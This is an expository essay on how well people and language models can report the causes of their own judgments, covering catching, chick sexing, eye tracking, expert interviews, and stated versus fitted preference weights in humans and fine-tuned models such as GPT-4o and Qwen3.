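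Shanks and St. John had argued that people may store the rules of grammar in something like the connection weights of a neural network, which it would be unfair to expect anyone to report. Reed and colleagues accept that the catching rule probably takes this form. They describe a small simulated network that used the angle of gaze to adjust running speed. After about 50 generations of selection for getting close to the ball, it used the same strategy as people, although it contained nothing like a sentence about angles. The second and third experiments therefore asked only which way the gaze moved, because people can normally tell whether they are looking up or down.

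The best reply to the sceptics is that poor questions could explain why people gave no answer, but not why most people confidently described a pattern of gaze that would make them miss the ball if they ran in a way that produced it. Their catching must rely on something other than the belief they reported. A sceptic can still say that they were faintly aware of the true pattern and that a plausible theory overrode that awareness, but even then their confidence came from the theory.

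### Corrections that people don't notice

The angle of gaze is a cue that people may never have had a reason to think about. They can also be wrong about where their own hand went. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (1998), 13 people traced straight lines away from themselves on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer-drawn line in its place. On some trials the computer tilted the line left or right by 2 to 10 degrees, so the hand had to veer the other way to make the line look straight.

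People made this correction consistently. But when the experimenters asked which way the hand had moved, participants grossly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They knew that the line looked straight, but not how their hand had moved to produce it. In a second session they answered by drawing the hand's direction with their eyes closed and were still inaccurate, so the difficulty was not just in finding the right words.

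People do notice larger disturbances. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, participants tracked a target while experimenters rotated the visual feedback from their movements. Participants did not distinguish a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it changed how they moved, but they did notice a 60-degree rotation.

A yes-or-no question can miss partial awareness. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. On 79% of trials the computer rotated the cursor's path, by about 20 degrees on average. After each movement, people said whether there had been a deviation and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. They reported 67% of the deviations. When they missed one, the further the cursor had strayed from the straight path, the less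 confident they were that there had been no deviation. In rating their confidence, they used almost all the information that had gone into their answers, equally so for "no" and "yes" answers.

Pereira and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that people barely monitor their movements, and it does challenge part of that idea. But their participants knew to look for deviations and could watch the cursor swerve, so an onlooker could have picked up some of the same evidence. The researchers calculated that someone relying only on how far the cursor strayed would have detected 42% of the deviations, so the participants probably had other evidence too. It may have been the feel of the joystick, but other features of the cursor's path could also have helped. Judging whether a cursor has deviated is also different from saying where one's hidden hand went, which Fourneret and Jeannerod's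 participants failed to do.

In the cursor task, people's confidence helped to show when they had missed a deviation of the cursor, but the catchers' confidence did not help to show which descriptions of gaze were right. A plausible explanation is that people in the cursor task based their confidence on evidence from the movement they had just made, while the catchers based theirs on a theory.

### Predicting one's own throws

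The basketball player Stephen Curry sometimes turns away from the basket before his shot reaches it, as if he already knew it would go in. *Can Stephen Curry really know?* (Maurer, Maurer and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether people can predict outcomes this way. Thirty students learned a virtual version of a pub game in which a ball on a string swings around a post to hit a target. They threw the ball by rotating a metal lever and lifting a finger to release it. After they had practiced for a while, the ball disappeared from the screen as they released it on every second throw, and they had two and a half seconds to say "hit" or "miss".

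Someone who hits the target 70% of the time and always predicts a hit will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about a particular throw. The researchers therefore calculated a separate chance level for each person. They multiplied the person's hit rate by how often he or she predicted a hit, multiplied the miss rate by how often he or she predicted a miss, and added the two results. The average chance level was 55.4%.

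The students' predictions were correct roughly 58% of the time, about three more in every hundred throws than chance would give. That is about 6% of the possible improvement from chance to perfect prediction. The researchers counted only clear hits and clear misses. A few people achieved 20% or more of the possible improvement, while others did no better than chance. Those who beat chance had some information about the individual throw, and since they could not see the ball's flight, it must have come from preparing or making the movement.

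Better throwers made better predictions (a correlation of 0.44), whereas more skilled ball players did not describe their gaze more accurately. Maurer and colleagues point out that skilled throwers might form better internal predictions or find them easier to report, and that the experiment can't fully separate the two. Predicting may also have interfered with throwing, since people hit the target on 72% of ordinary throws but only 56% of those they had to predict. However, they knew they would not see the results of the throws they predicted, which may have made them less careful. The people whose throwing suffered most tended to predict worst.

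Even a correct prediction is weak evidence that students know how they made the throw. In this game, the ball's path depends on the lever's angle and speed at release, and many combinations of the two produce a hit. A student who correctly predicts a miss may not know whether the lever was moving too fast or the finger came off too late.

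## Drawing out what experts see

Like the students in the throwing game, experts who judge things by eye are often surer of their verdict than of their reasons for it. People who train new experts need those reasons, so researchers have tried harder than usual to get them. They have asked experts to mark photographs, tracked their eye movements, and questioned them at length about a single event. Whether the resulting account names the cues the expert used and whether it helps beginners improve need separate tests, because an account can help beginners even if it names the wrong cues.

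### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Outward signs of sex, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear, so professional sexers open the chick's vent, under the tail, and look at a bump the size of a pinhead, which they call the bead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

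Philosophers and psychologists often cite chicken sexing as a skill that experts can't explain. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One sexer recalled a former colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." This is an anecdote about a hard case, not a finding about the whole job.

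For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. He circled the bead. The researchers then compared the beads and saw that the males' bulged outwards, while the females' were flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed with it. Some other sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

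The common story is exaggerated, since the sexers knew where they were looking and some could roughly describe what they saw. But Carlson only pointed to the place. The researchers found the difference in shape and stated the rule, which he then accepted. His agreement with their suggestion is only weak evidence that he had been using the rule.

To test whether the rule was useful, Biederman and Shiffrar showed the photographs to 36 students and faculty members who had never sexed a chick. All knew that half the chicks were male. Those at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Those at another took the test again without any help. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, judged the same photographs.

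| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | Not tested again |

The novices who read the sheet did better than people who had done the job for decades, but the photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, which lowered the professionals' scores. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The professionals were still well below the 99% they reported reaching at work, perhaps because a sexer can press on a live chick's bead and watch it change shape. The researchers had also worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs, with the sexes marked, so the rule may fit those photographs better than it fits chicks in general.

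The novices were not ready for a hatchery either. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 90% of the time would have lost $2.60 on every hundred chicks, even if they could handle the birds and keep up the pace.

### Whether the rule describes the expert

The best evidence that professionals use something like the rule comes from their mistakes. Before the novices read the sheet, they and the professionals mostly found different pictures hard (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.82. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a hollow bead seem to bulge, and all five professionals called it a male.

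This suggests that both groups relied on how the bead looked, but they may have used that information differently. The professionals said they matched chicks to "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. A sexer who compares each bead with remembered ones will usually give the same answer as a novice who checks for a bulge, and a misleading photograph would fool both, because most of the male beads the sexer remembers also bulge.

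Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that sexers need the types mainly for rare chicks whose beads have no clear shape. That would fit the sexers' own estimates that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but more than three years to reach their best.

Horsey suggests how a rule could help a beginner without describing what an expert does. On this view, instruction draws the learner's attention to the right place, and after many examples the learner unconsciously picks up which features matter there. The sheet could then accurately describe what trainees do in their first week but not what they do ten years later.

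None of the sexers remembered seeing a simple diagram like the one on the sheet during their training. They had learned on live birds, with experts checking their answers. A sexer who says "I just see it" may never have had a reason to put the difference into words, and may be able to if given a photograph and a pencil. By the sensitivity criterion, failing to explain a skill when asked should not be taken as evidence that someone couldn't explain it under skilled questioning.

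### Where people think they looked

When an expert names a cue, an obvious check is whether the expert looks at it. An eye tracker can record where people look, and they see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. The eyes jump from place to place about three or four times a second, and the pauses between jumps are called fixations.

People are poor at reporting where they have looked. In one experiment in *You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016), participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then had to spot what had changed in a new version. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had just looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that the clicks were not random, but were no more accurate than guesses about where someone else might have looked. Someone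 who has just viewed an office can guess that they looked at the desk without remembering it.

Even showing people their gaze as they search hardly helps them report where they looked. Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Even if I showed you where you looked*. They had 17 people search crowded cartoon scenes, sometimes with a bright spotlight that followed their eyes. The researchers drew circles around the real and reported fixations and measured how much the circles overlapped. The overlap was 26% without the spotlight and 28% with it, compared with 21% expected by chance and a ceiling of 66%.

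Recalling a dozen places is difficult, so a recognition test might bring out more. In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues showed people two eye paths drawn over a scene they had searched earlier and asked which was theirs. People did no better than chance when the other path came from someone looking for the same thing. They did better when the other person had been looking for something else, choosing correctly 77% of the time in one comparison. But they could have done so by remembering what they had been looking for and choosing the path that led to it.

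The delay might have explained the failures, so in another experiment people made a simple eye movement towards a cross and immediately watched a replay of either their own movement or someone else's. They still could not tell whose it was, even when their eyes had overshot or undershot the cross and had to correct. They tended to claim the accurate movements as their own.

Clarke and colleagues also found evidence of how people arrive at their answers. Participants looked at a scene for three seconds, named about five objects from it, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. From the responses, the researchers estimated how likely people were to say yes:

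| What the person had done | Chance of saying "I looked at it" |
|---|---|
| Neither looked at the object nor named it | 14% |
| Looked at it but not named it | 33% |
| Named it but not looked at it | 63% |

People seem to have reasoned that if they remembered an object, they must have looked at it. That is usually true, so it is a good way to guess. Clarke and colleagues conclude that people have little or no memory of where they looked. "Little" seems more accurate than "no", since looking at an unnamed object more than doubled the chance that people said they had looked at it.

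Other experiments also find some awareness. In *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018), people reported about a quarter of the times their eyes jumped by mistake to a distracting object that appeared suddenly. They were more likely to notice the mistake if their eyes had stayed on the object longer. *In pursuit of saccade awareness* (2026) reported similarly low awareness of the small jumps that the eyes make to catch up with a moving object.

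### What radiologists say about their search

The people in these experiments had no particular reason to keep track of where they looked, but radiologists do, because they can easily miss a tumour in an area they never look at. Many textbooks tell them to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order, perhaps starting with the windpipe and ending with the soft tissue and bones.

*Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which most radiologists, trainees and medical students said they view images in a fixed order. Studies that recorded eye movements did not find one. Older recordings also showed that radiologists never looked directly at large parts of the lungs, although they reported scanning the lungs adequately. They may have been describing the procedure they had learned, as Ericsson and Simon would expect of someone who can't remember the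 details of a task.

The claim that a search is "adequate" is harder to refute than the claim that it is done "in a fixed order", because a radiologist may not need to look everywhere. Kok and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 11 students, ten trainees and nine radiologists as they inspected normal chest X-rays. When each image was divided into 49 squares, radiologists looked at about half of them and students at 63%, yet the radiologists were faster and, if anything, more accurate.

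The researchers also compared the order in which each person reached the squares on different X-rays. On their scale, 0 means the same order every time and 1 means completely different orders. Students averaged 0.89 and radiologists 0.85, so the radiologists were only slightly more consistent. But a radiologist who always checked the windpipe, then the heart, then the lungs could still get a high score by moving around differently within the lungs. The researchers did not ask participants to describe their order, so the experiment can't show whether the more consistent ones were aware of the order they followed.

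Kok and colleagues then tested whether the textbook advice is useful. They trained 75 second-year medical students with a half-hour video and five practice images. One group learned to follow a fixed order, another to cover the whole image in any order, and a third to look at whatever caught their attention. The fixed-order group did no better on the test than the group that followed its attention, and the group that tried to cover the whole image did worst. A longer course might have worked better, but so far the radiologists' rule has less support than the chick sexers' rule, both as a description of what experts do and as a lesson for beginners.

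Cricket coaches also tell batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and Bermúdez notes in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?* that expert batters seem to believe they do. But eye tracking shows that their gaze jumps ahead of the ball to where they expect it to bounce. More expert batters make this jump faster.

Eye tracking can show that someone did not look where they say they looked, but it can't show which cues they used. Wu and Wolfe describe a study of clinicians who missed lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In about 30% of the misses, the clinicians never looked directly at the nodule. In another 25% they looked at it briefly, and in the remaining 45% they looked at it for a long time or more than once but did not report it. So a clinician could truthfully say "I looked there" without having used what was there. People can also use cues they didn't look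 at directly, because they pick up some information from outside the centre of their gaze.

The recordings can still reveal things the experts have not reported. In another study that Wu and Wolfe discuss, radiologists performed better after researchers told them which spots they had dwelt on but not marked. Something suspicious had apparently drawn their gaze, though they had dismissed it or never consciously considered it.

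### The critical decision method

In 1940, when Britain feared an invasion, it had too few people who could recognise aircraft quickly. Horsey recounts that the country's expert spotters had no idea how they had acquired their skill or how to teach it. Training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error.

Decades later, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method, an interview for experts in this position. The interviewer asks the expert to choose a real and unusual incident in which their experience made a difference, and to recount it from beginning to end. Together they work out a timeline and mark the moments when the expert could have done something else. The interviewer then goes back over each moment with more specific questions, such as what the expert could see, hear or smell, whether it reminded them of anything, and what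 someone with less experience might have done.

Asking experts about one incident makes it harder for them to answer with a general rule. Bermúdez describes a 2002 study in which golfers listed the steps of a typical putt and then the steps of the putt they had just made. Experts gave longer descriptions of a typical putt than novices did, but the shortest descriptions of their last putt. A fluent general account may therefore be poor evidence of what the expert did on a particular occasion. Experts should find an unusual incident easier to recall than a routine putt, because they probably had to pay attention to it.

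Klein and colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, the officers who direct firefighters at the scene. Many first said that they did not make decisions but simply knew what to do. One lieutenant had led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, he felt that something was wrong, and he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited his escape to a sixth sense. Under detailed questioning, he recalled that the room had been too hot for such a small fire, and too quiet, since the floor was muffling the noise from below.

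The lieutenant could not explain his decision when first asked, but he gave a sensible explanation under skilled questioning. By the time of the interview, however, he already knew about the basement fire. Anyone who knows that a large fire was burning under the floor can work out that the room would be hot, the noise would be muffled and water on the kitchen fire would do little good, so a firefighter who had only read about the incident might have named the same cues. Even if the lieutenant did notice the quiet at the time, it may not have influenced his order to leave.

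Researchers usually have no ground truth to settle such questions, because nobody recorded what the commander noticed and nobody can repeat the fire with one cue missing. They can more easily test whether the cues are useful. When they used the method with nurses who cared for premature babies, the nurses described signs of infection that they had not been able to list at first. A hospital can check whether those signs predict infection. If they do, they are worth teaching to new nurses, even if the nurse who named them had relied on something else.

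Researchers use replays of people's own eye movements to prompt them to explain what they were doing (Wermeskerken et al., 2017). A replay gives an interview with an expert a factual starting point, but the explanation may still be a guess. Participants in Clarke and colleagues' experiments could not tell their own replays from other people's, so an expert might explain a stranger's eye movements just as readily. Interviewers could test this by sometimes showing experts someone else's replay.

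The most direct test is to change a cue and see whether the judgment changes. Horsey describes a case where this happened by accident. Experienced bird-watchers often recognise a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to say which features produce it. A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, they saw that it was a very common wader that had lost its tail. The tail, or the outline it completes, had evidently been part of what they recognised.

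Experimenters can do this deliberately. Most people feel they recognise written words as wholes. In a 1987 experiment that Horsey describes, people read a question such as "Is it a flower?", then saw a word and said whether it fitted. When the word was "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. The mistake suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds before they reached the meaning, a step few readers would mention if asked how they read.

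## Comparing stated weights with the weights that choices reveal

Changing one cue can show whether it affects a judgment. When a judgment depends on several cues, we also want to know how much each one counts. Researchers can estimate this from a long series of choices and compare the estimates, called fitted weights, with the weights the chooser states. They have done this with stockbrokers, people choosing homes and films, and language models.

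### A worked example

Suppose a tenant repeatedly chooses between two flats. Monthly rents range from £800 to £1,600, sizes from 30 to 70 square metres, and distances to work from 0 to 10 kilometres. These units are not comparable, so we first rescale each attribute to run from 0 for the lowest value on offer to 1 for the highest.

| Attribute | Flat A | Flat B | Rescaled difference (A minus B) | Fitted weight | Weight × difference |
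|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | £1,000 | £1,200 | −0.25 | −8 | +2.0 |
| Size | 40 m² | 60 m² | −0.50 | +4 | −2.0 |
| Distance | 2 km | 6 km | −0.40 | −2 | +0.8 |

The last column adds up to 0.8 in favour of flat A. Logistic regression, a standard method for choices between two options, turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.8), so the tenant should choose A about 69% of the time. The researcher does not know the weights in advance, so a computer searches for the weights that make the tenant's actual choices, over perhaps a hundred pairs of flats, most probable.

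The tenant then states how much each attribute mattered, on a scale from −100 to 100. We put the fitted weights on the same scale by making the largest, ignoring sign, equal to 100. This gives −100 for rent, 50 for size and −25 for distance. Suppose the tenant says −60, 80 and −50. To correlate the two sets, we subtract each set's average, which leaves −75, 75 and 0 for the fitted weights and −50, 90 and −40 for the stated ones. We multiply these in pairs and add the results to get 10,500. The two sums of squares are 11,250 and 12,200, and dividing 10,500 by the square root of their product gives a correlation of 0.90.

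The correlation is high mainly because the tenant got the signs of the weights right, and almost anyone could guess that tenants dislike high rents and long journeys. But the tenant said that size mattered most, when rent mattered twice as much as size. If we ignore the signs and compare the revealed weights (100, 50 and 25) with the stated ones (60, 80 and 50), the correlation is only 0.14.

The fitted weights can be wrong too, especially when attributes are correlated. Suppose rent rises with size so regularly that the rescaled difference in rent equals the difference in size for every pair of flats. The choices then depend only on the sum of the two weights, −8 + 4 = −4. Weights of −4 for rent and 0 for size would predict the same choices, as would 0 and −4, so we can't tell from the choices which weights are right. In a real housing market, rent and size are less closely correlated, so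 the regression will produce an answer, but a few different choices could change it a lot. A tenant who described their own weights perfectly might then get a poor score. Experimenters can avoid this by inventing flats whose attributes vary independently.

### Experts who name more factors than they seem to use

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed describing a clinician's judgments with a formula that weights each piece of information about the patient. Hoffman used "paramorphic" to caution that a formula can predict someone's judgments without reproducing the thinking behind them. Fitted weights are therefore a ground truth for how much each factor affected a person's choices, but not for how the person reached them.

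In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked a stockbroker for the smallest number of factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker picked 11, including dividend yield and the company's prospects for the coming year, and gave detailed reasons for each. Slovic then invented 128 companies, giving each factor one of two values, such as a high or low yield. Over three weeks, the broker and a colleague rated how strongly they would recommend each company's shares.

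Only six of the 11 factors had a significant effect of their own on the first broker's ratings. Slovic suggested that using all 11 at once may have been too hard. But some factors mattered in combination. For example, the broker preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Counting only the separate effects therefore understates how much information he used. Also, 128 ratings might be too few to detect a small effect.

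Slovic showed the broker a graph of the pattern for dividends and asked him to explain it. The broker replied that a promising company does not usually pay large dividends, whereas a large dividend makes up for poor prospects. The explanation is sensible, but he gave it after seeing the result, much as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson agreed with a sketch that researchers had already drawn. Another broker could probably have explained the graph just as well.

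The brokers had also divided 100 points among the 11 factors to show how much each had influenced their ratings. Their accuracy depended on how Slovic measured influence. When he measured it by how much each factor shifted the average rating, the first broker's points matched very closely and the second broker's less closely. Neither broker's points matched well when he used the share of the variation in the ratings that each factor explained.

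The measures differ because the second one squares the effects. In the flats example, the fitted weights for rent, size and distance are in the ratio 100 to 50 to 25. Their shares of the total are 57%, 29% and 14%, but after squaring they become 76%, 19% and 5%. A tenant who gave distance 14 points out of 100 would be right on the first measure but would overstate its importance almost threefold on the second.

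Slovic thought the first measure was better, partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. This assumption is reasonable when describing experts, but we can't make it when testing self-knowledge. If we choose the ground truth because it agrees with the self-reports, that agreement isn't evidence that the self-reports are accurate.

Three years later, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the field in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971) and concluded that stated and fitted weights often differ seriously. Judges tend to overrate minor factors and underrate how much they depend on a few major ones, so they claim to use more information than their choices show. Squaring would produce the same pattern even in someone with perfect insight, so the choice of measure may explain part of the finding. By the late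 1970s, other psychologists disputed the conclusion, citing studies in which the two sets of weights agreed well.

### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger set of experiments, with 1,144 participants in the United States. Each chooser made 100 choices between two imaginary homes or two real films, using a table of nine attributes for each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

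Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people weighed up all the attributes and added them together, as earlier researchers had assumed everyone does. Others relied on a single attribute, treated every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noted which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues allowed for these shortcuts when they estimated each person's weights.

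The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in the experiment on films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding such people lowered the averages to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and to 0.52 for films, where there were fewer of them. The correlation for films might be lower because people knew their own weights less well, or because the weights were harder to measure. Films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too, which makes the two weights hard to separate.

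Some of this accuracy could come from common sense, as the tenant's did. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 other people all the choices one chooser had made and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the chooser's weights. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. The choosers must have known something the observers could not infer from the choices or general knowledge.

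They may have known it without introspecting on these choices, for instance by remembering a flat they once hated. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in ways such as age and background also did no better than other observers, which counts against the idea that choosers relied on beliefs about people like themselves. These checks are indirect, and Morris and colleagues accept that they do not rule out such explanations.

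People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which of the three shortcuts they had used and which they had not, compared with 17% by chance. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 36% for the experiments on homes, which was almost exactly right. But they greatly underestimated how well people knew what mattered to them, predicting an average correlation of only 0.44 between stated and revealed weights.

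Farber (2026) got a very different result with food choices. The study asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and to rank the attributes by importance. The attribute people ranked first was the one that carried the most weight in their choices for only 12.9% of them, when picking at random would give about 11%. People may have less insight into their food choices, or may not like to admit that taste matters more to them than health. But 27 choices are also very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed a large number.

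### Giving a model preferences and asking for them

With a language model, researchers can set the preference weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Each kind of option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one.

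The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each character. These examples never mentioned the weights. When the models chose between new pairs of options, the weights fitted to their choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones. The models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly.

Plunkett and colleagues showed the models two options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, but not which option they would choose. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

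Versions of the models that had not been trained on the characters' choices answered the same questions. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models' accuracy did not come from common sense about what people want in a flat.

The models could have reached a correlation of 0.54 without knowing how large the weights were. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that answers only 50 or −50 will score about 0.87 if it always gets the direction right, and about 0.52 if it gets the direction right four times out of five. Knowing the directions is still real knowledge, because they were random, but much less than knowing the weights.

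Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report. They gave them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, whose weights the models had encountered only through choices. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers point out that this is similar to the highest accuracy seen in people, but the tests are too different for a close comparison:

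| Who made the choices | Source of the preferences | Stated against fitted weights | Comparison without inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (first experiment) | Their own | 0.80 | 0.63, observers who saw the choices |
| People choosing films | Their own | 0.57 | 0.32, observers who saw the choices |
| GPT-4o | Random, learned from examples | 0.54 | 0.10, untuned model that did not see the choices |
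| GPT-4o after training on reports | Random, learned from examples | 0.74 | Same untuned model |

The human figures are averages of each person's own correlation over nine attributes, while the models' figures pool attributes from many characters. Common sense about preferences could also help people but not the models, whose weights were random. But the untuned models had much less information than the human observers, so they were easier to beat.

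The training on reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, about whom the models had only their existing beliefs. Training raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for fine-tuned preferences, because a model's common sense about Jean Valjean could produce both its choices and its report. The training may have taught the models to express that common sense better, for instance by using negative numbers more readily.

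### Accurate reports without training to report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models with public weights, so they could examine what changed inside the models. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, in each layer, using only choices as training data.

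Models of every size learned to choose correctly, but in the main comparison only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. In a more carefully tuned version of that model, accurate reports came later than accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training was ordinary practice at choosing, and it is unclear how this made the reports accurate.

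This does not happen reliably. The researchers tried 15 training settings and kept the one with the best combination of choices and reports, so they selected partly for accurate reports even though they never trained the model to give them. When they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4 models, some runs of the large model chose well but reported poorly. Two of the smaller Qwen3 models did worse than guessing and tended to report the opposite of what they chose, for reasons nobody yet knows.

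Atkinson and colleagues found that the timing was related to where in the network the preferences were stored. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, the later, accurate version of the model lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. If a preference first takes effect near the end of the network, it may be too late to influence the layers that prepare a report. The researchers tested this on a 40-layer model that normally failed to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when it could change only later layers.

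They then tested whether accurate models use the same parts for choosing and for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each for a single new character. One adapter in each pair was trained on top of the accurate version of the large model, and the other on top of the inaccurate version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then scored the similarity of the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

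The estimates were only approximate, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched off all but the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then measured how well the remaining parts did the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is better evidence than a correlation between reports and choices because it bears on whether the report depends on the same information as the choice.

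The two groups overlapped, however, so the method can't yet be used to tell whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. All the accurate adapters also used one version of the large model, while all the inaccurate ones used the other, and those versions may differ in ways unrelated to self-report. A comparison of 100 characters within a single model avoids this problem. The characters it reported more accurately showed more overlap between choosing and reporting, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from barely above zero to 0.38.

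### Monitoring a choice or remembering a preference

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the random weights are a strong control against guessing, but object that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. A model that says Macbeth likes low ceilings may be monitoring how it makes the choice, or it may just be retrieving a fact it has learned about Macbeth. The paper's wider criticisms concern other kinds of test.

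Plunkett and colleagues had also acknowledged that fine-tuning might have given the models two separate tendencies, one to choose low ceilings and another to say that they prefer them. If so, a researcher could change the models' choices without changing their reports. Atkinson and colleagues found that at least some of the same parts of their accurate models contribute to both choices and reports, which makes this less likely for those models.

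But using a shared store of preferences is not monitoring either. A model could use the same stored preference to choose a flat and to describe what Macbeth wants, without representing anything about how it chooses. That description could still count as introspection about the preference, but not about the process of choosing.

The same objection applies to people. Someone in Morris and colleagues' experiments might decide after a few pairs to go by the size of the home, follow that rule, and recall it at the end. This would explain why people who chose by a single attribute described their choices so accurately, and why they did better than observers, who were never told the rule. Ericsson and Simon's card sorters similarly stated a rule and then almost always followed it. Reports from people who weighed several attributes are harder to explain this way, but these people also answered after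 100 choices and may have reported a general belief about what they care about.

Morris and colleagues suggest changing how people choose in a way they would not expect, for example with subtle visual cues that affect how much weight they give an attribute. Someone who reports only a stored preference should give the same weights as before, while someone who monitored the choices should report the change. The same test would make sense for a model. A model that had learned to prefer low ceilings might choose a high one because of something in the prompt. If it reported from memory, it would still say that it preferred low ceilings, and would be wrong about the choice it had just made.

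## Experiments in which the real cause is hidden from the person

Since at least 1931, psychologists have been influencing people in ways they don't expect and then asking them to explain what they did. Typically, the researcher gives a hint or a piece of information to some participants but not others, then compares how the two groups behave. If the groups differ, the hint caused the difference. If everyone who got the hint denies that it influenced them, at least some of them are wrong. Researchers have since used the same idea on language models by planting hints in their prompts.

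*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many such experiments and reports several new ones. It argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people asked to name a cause pick a plausible one, based on their culture's common theories about why people act. Their answer is correct when the real cause happens to be plausible.

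### Cords, detergents and stockings

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Most could not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

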